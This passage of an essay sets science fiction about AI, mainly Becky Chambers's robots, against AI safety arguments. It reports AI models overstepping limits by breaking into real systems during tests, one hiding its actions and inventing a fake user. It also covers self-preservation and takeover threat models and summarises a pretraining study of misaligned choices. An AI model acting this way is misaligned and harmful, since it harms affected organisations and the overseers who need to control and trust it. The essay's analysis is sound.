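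This defence works for Dex's story but not for the Awakening, which happened when people did not have enough. Chambers also misses a chance to test the peace in the sequel, when Mosscap and Dex visit the people who reject automation. Dex warns Mosscap that it embodies everything these people disapprove of, and Anello braced herself for a standoff. Instead, Mosscap and Dex go fishing with a local and talk about religion. The scene is lovely, but the villagers have only a principle at stake, because nothing Mosscap does threatens their livelihood.

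Ordinary Pangans at the time of the Awakening had good reasons to let the robots go. Robots had taken their jobs, and the factories were ruining the moon. The robots asked only to live on wild land, and they needed no food, money or power over anybody. This makes people's agreement much easier to believe than if they had been giving up something they wanted to keep. The factory owners, however, were about to lose their whole workforce, and Chambers does not explain why companies like Wescon Textiles let the robots they owned leave.

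## Where the stories disagree: goals, consent and coexistence

Panga's factory owners could have responded to the Awakening by trying to switch the machines off, as Skynet's operators do in *Terminator 2*. People's first response differs across these four settings, and so do the machines' goals.

| Setting | What people do once machines have minds | What the machines want | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
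| *R.U.R.* | Go on selling them as workers and soldiers | Radius wants no master, and then to be master | The robots kill everyone except Alquist |
| Skynet (*Terminator 2*) | Try to shut it down | To survive | Nuclear war, then a war against the survivors |
| Galactic Commons | Sell them and ban them from lifelike bodies | Company, the safety of the people around them and, in Sidra's case, a life of her own | No revolt, but AIs remain property |
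| Panga | Offer them citizenship and let them go | To leave the cities and observe the wilderness | Two centuries of peace without contact |

Peace could depend on what the machines want, how people first treat them, or whether the two sides have anything to fight over. Treatment can't be the whole explanation, since people buy and sell conscious machines in both *R.U.R.* and the Galactic Commons, but only Čapek's robots revolt. Their goals seem to make the difference. Radius wants to be master over others, and an offer of citizenship would only have freed him from his own master. In *Terminator 2*, how people first treat the machine matters more. Skynet attacks when its operators panic, and the film gives no clear reason why it would have attacked if they had talked to it instead.

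On Panga, the robots want something harmless, people are generous, and neither side needs what the other has, so it is impossible to tell which of these conditions keeps the peace. The Wayfarers novels are a harder test because people there want the AIs' labour and the law is cruel. Peace depends mostly on the AIs' good nature and partly on their fear of the law. Because a novelist chooses both the machines' wishes and the outcome, four stories cannot establish cause and effect, but they make it easier to see what each author had to assume.

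### Wanting little

Chambers's biggest assumption is that her robots want very little. They do not try to multiply, and they would rather die than repair themselves forever.

AI safety researchers have a well-known reason to doubt that a capable machine would be like this, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. Almost any goal would give a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems can't prove any more once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and electricity, which would help it prove more. Such a machine could come into conflict with people without hating them, because they control the off switch and use resources it could use. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on choices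 such as preserving themselves, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, because these would serve a wide range of goals.

Bostrom's argument is strongest for goals that a machine can always pursue further, and much weaker for a goal that is easy to satisfy. By his reasoning, Mosscap, a robot that wants to marvel at the world, should hoard spare parts and keep people out of the forest, because it could marvel for longer if it never broke down and might see more wildlife if people stayed away. Chambers has a good answer about the spare parts, since her robots want to understand nature and believe that living forever would get in the way. Her answer about the forest is that Mosscap is happy enough in a cave and doesn't need more of anything.

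Even a modest goal needs some protection, though. If the Pangans took back the wild half of the continent, the robots would lose the one thing they asked for and would have a reason to resist. Whether and how they resisted would depend on what else they cared about. Sidra, for example, saves herself from deletion without harming Owl.

The larger difficulty is how a machine would come to have goals like Mosscap's. When the robots on Panga became conscious, they wanted to look at a forest, though nobody had given them that goal. This was lucky for the humans there. Companies that build AI cannot count on such luck. They have to instil goals through training, and Paul Christiano thinks they do not know how to do this reliably.

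Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals run things on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He puts the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. This estimate is one expert's judgement rather than a calculation, and he admitted it was hard to say what counts as a high risk.

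His definition does not mention hatred or consciousness. He thinks many people would probably die, but he would call it a takeover even if nobody did, because people would no longer govern themselves. By that standard, the kindly Oversoul in Orson Scott Card's novel has taken over its planet.

Christiano's reasons have to do with training. In a September statement reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), he said that reinforcement learning teaches models to get as much reward as they can. Researchers have long thought that this might lead AI agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover their tracks, and he believes recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, warned that being intelligent and "wanting what we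 want" are very different things. Chambers's robots gain minds and harmless wants at the same moment, in the Awakening.

The behaviour of AI systems in 2026 fits neither kind of story very well. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept reasoning that none of this was real, despite considerable evidence that it was. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness, and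 found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment. These models did harm by persisting with a job, whereas Radius refuses to work for people and the robots of Panga walk away from their jobs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The finding about concealment applies only to the four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate British government test, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Christiano told his Toronto audience that in this test the model had tried to hide its actions and had invented a fake user to pressure a software maintainer.

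### Agreeing to work

Robots on Panga can refuse work, and one that enjoys a task, as Mosscap enjoys lighting the stove, can stop whenever it likes. AI companies, by contrast, aim to build a system that wants to do what they ask. This wrongs nobody if the system has no interests of its own, but whether any present system has them is unsettled. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) hold that a system merits moral consideration if, on our evidence, there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests.

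They use the story of Emma to explain what could go wrong. In the late 21st century, a company called OpenMind creates Emma by emulating a human brain. Thousands of volunteers have eagerly agreed to let the company scan their brains, and Emma starts out as a rough average of them. At first her processing is so jumbled that she can hardly have beliefs or desires. OpenMind adjusts her through the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity before she can think coherently, then secretly places her in simulated situations to see how she behaves.

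Unlike the volunteers, Emma could not have consented. At the start there is nobody with wishes to consult, and by the time she can answer questions about her treatment, the company has shaped her wishes. Sidra is in a milder version of the same position when Pepper offers her a body, because her makers designed her to be accommodating. Bradley and Saad argue that confining a being like Emma, spying on her and modifying her goals would be likely to wrong her deeply, so people should delay building such systems until the ethical problems are resolved. They don't recommend building unaligned systems instead, and they don't think ethical alignment is impossible.

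One reply is that humans don't choose their genes or upbringing either, yet we accept that they can consent. It shows that a desire can be someone's own even if somebody else helped to produce it. But Jane 23's childhood in *A Closed and Common Orbit* suggests a limit to this reply. The Mothers praise her for staying on task, and if she had grown up happy to sort scrap, her happiness would have been weak evidence of consent, because the society that raised her profited from her work and kept her from learning that there was anything else. Owl shapes Jane at least as much, but answers her questions and prepares her to leave. A company that trains an AI to enjoy its work profits from the result, as Jane's makers did. The company could still come closer to Owl's example by letting the AI turn down tasks and treating its refusals as information.

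Annalee Newitz, who writes fiction about robot workers, is more suspicious of the owners. In *robots are obsessed with 1990s web aesthetics*, Newitz describes an ownership class that wants both violent control over workers and their endless care and attention. Newitz would rather start by asking where robots will want to live and work, a question Chambers's Pangans let the robots answer for themselves.

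Consent and safety conflict most sharply over shutdown. Chambers's robots decided for themselves to accept death. A company worried by Bostrom's argument would want its machines to accept being switched off just as calmly, and would try to train them to. Their acceptance might look identical from outside, but they would not have chosen it freely for their own reasons, as the robots did. If Christiano is even roughly right about the odds, people still have a strong reason to want it as a safety feature, at least until they can tell a peaceful AI like Mosscap from a dangerous one like Skynet.

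### Living apart and living together

In *Dune*, people get rid of thinking machines in a crusade. Camestros Felapton's *Robots in the Wilderness* (2026) calls the split on Panga an "amicable separation" by comparison, and places Mosscap in a small tradition of robots who have become something like nature spirits. In Hayao Miyazaki's film *Castle in the Sky* (1986), robots that were once weapons tend an overgrown garden in a city their makers abandoned long ago. In *The Wild Robot* (2024), a robot washes up on a wild shore and tries to help the animals, at first with comically bad results. Felapton notes that she goes from serving humans to serving the forest. These robots are gentle in places with few or no people. Panga is unusual because its people thrive too, but they and the robots still keep to different halves of a continent.

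Distance also makes the Parting Promise easy to enforce. If people built a road into the wild half, the robots would notice, and any villager who saw Mosscap would know that a robot had come back.

Present-day AI has no wilderness to leave for, as Chambers's robots did. An essayist for Audible, who praises those robots for choosing nature, notes that AI is now in our phones, our browsers and even the document in which the essay is being written. This software runs on computers that people build, power and pay for. To leave, a model would have to take somebody's data centre, and its users would lose whatever they relied on it for.

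The Wayfarers novels are closer to this situation, since long-haul crews depend on an AI to run their ship. Newitz's novella *Automatic Noodle* (2025) is closer still. According to Valeiras Fernández's *Review of Automatic Noodle* in *SFRA Review*, four service robots wake up in an abandoned takeaway kitchen in San Francisco in 2064, after a war. They have to earn money without alerting the authorities or their creditors, so they reopen the kitchen as a noodle restaurant. Bad reviews nearly put it out of business, and people complain that robots have come to take their jobs. The robots are as kind as Mosscap, but their need for customers and an income leads to conflicts that Panga's robots can avoid.

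Christiano thinks that living together also makes a hostile machine harder to stop. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that an AI could recruit human allies or play off people whose goals conflict. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it. Skynet needs missiles because everyone in the films can see that it is the enemy, but an AI that people use and partly trust might not need them.

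### Do the stories change anything?

Some researchers think that fiction affects how AI turns out. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes the frustration of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, with its early press coverage. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures program, says that when it first talked about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. The institute now sponsors a worldbuilding competition and a scriptwriting contest to encourage more hopeful stories. One winning script is set in a town where AI serves everybody equally and a once-in-a-generation murder shakes the residents, which sounds like the test that reviewers of Monk and Robot wished Chambers had set for Panga.

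Stories could influence AI through its users. Scientific American cites an MIT Media Lab study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile feedback loop that led it to behave that way. Stories could also influence AI more directly, because language models learn from text that includes fiction about AI.

Tice and colleagues tested the second possibility by training small language models that differed only in their training material about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and trained on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including mentions of villains like HAL 9000. Two more got the ordinary text plus about one per cent of extra, machine-written documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case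 and well in the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The extra documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, while a second set tested whether any effect would spread to other situations.

The models chose the harmful action this often:

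| Training material | Questions matched by the extra documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples therefore had a much larger effect than bad ones, and adding good examples worked better than removing talk of AI. The benefit also lasted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But after the same later training, the model with extra bad examples did slightly better than the ordinary one, which counts against the idea that stories like *The Terminator* make AIs misbehave.

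This is real evidence that descriptions of AI can shape a model's choices, but picking one of two written answers is very different from acting in the world, and the models tested were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones. The evidence about novels is weaker because the extra documents mixed science fiction passages and film plots with research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, and the main comparison does not separate their effects.

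Chambers's AIs also probably wouldn't count as good examples. In the test scenarios, deception, avoiding shutdown and preserving one's own goals count as misaligned. Sidra secretly gets a friend to remove her honesty protocol and then stops a routine that is replacing her with another AI, and the robots of Panga all quit. Readers admire them for it. A developer looking for training material would probably prefer Lovey, who gives up the body she was going to have. The helpful documents in the experiment often showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, but Mosscap rarely faces such a choice.

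### Chambers and generative AI

Readers who love Mosscap have asked Chambers what she thinks of generative AI, systems that produce text and images after training on large amounts of human work. She does not use it, and she gives her reasons in a zine. In *I Do Not Like These Robots*, a short note named after the zine, Szadkowski (2026) says that she keeps it in her pocket for conversations about the subject. He finds her refusal unsurprising.

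Valeiras Fernández likes *Automatic Noodle* but finds it harder to keep fictional robots and real products apart, and calls advocating for AI rights "a bold move nowadays and probably an unfortunate one". Companies are using generative AI to replace artists, writers and translators, and the technology damages the environment. Newitz's robots represent immigrants who are accused of taking jobs, and the comparison becomes uncomfortable when employers really are replacing people with software. Valeiras Fernández mostly blames those employers, who save money because they don't have to give software fair pay or labour rights.

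The complaint has less force against Monk and Robot. On Panga, machines had taken everyone's jobs, and people got their work back when the robots stopped working and left. A reader can want Mosscap to be free and still object to a company that replaces a translator with a chatbot, because in both cases the objection is to the machine's owner. The risk is that readers who like Mosscap will also grow fond of products that companies give a friendly voice, much as the crews in Wayfarers grew attached to ship AIs with faces.
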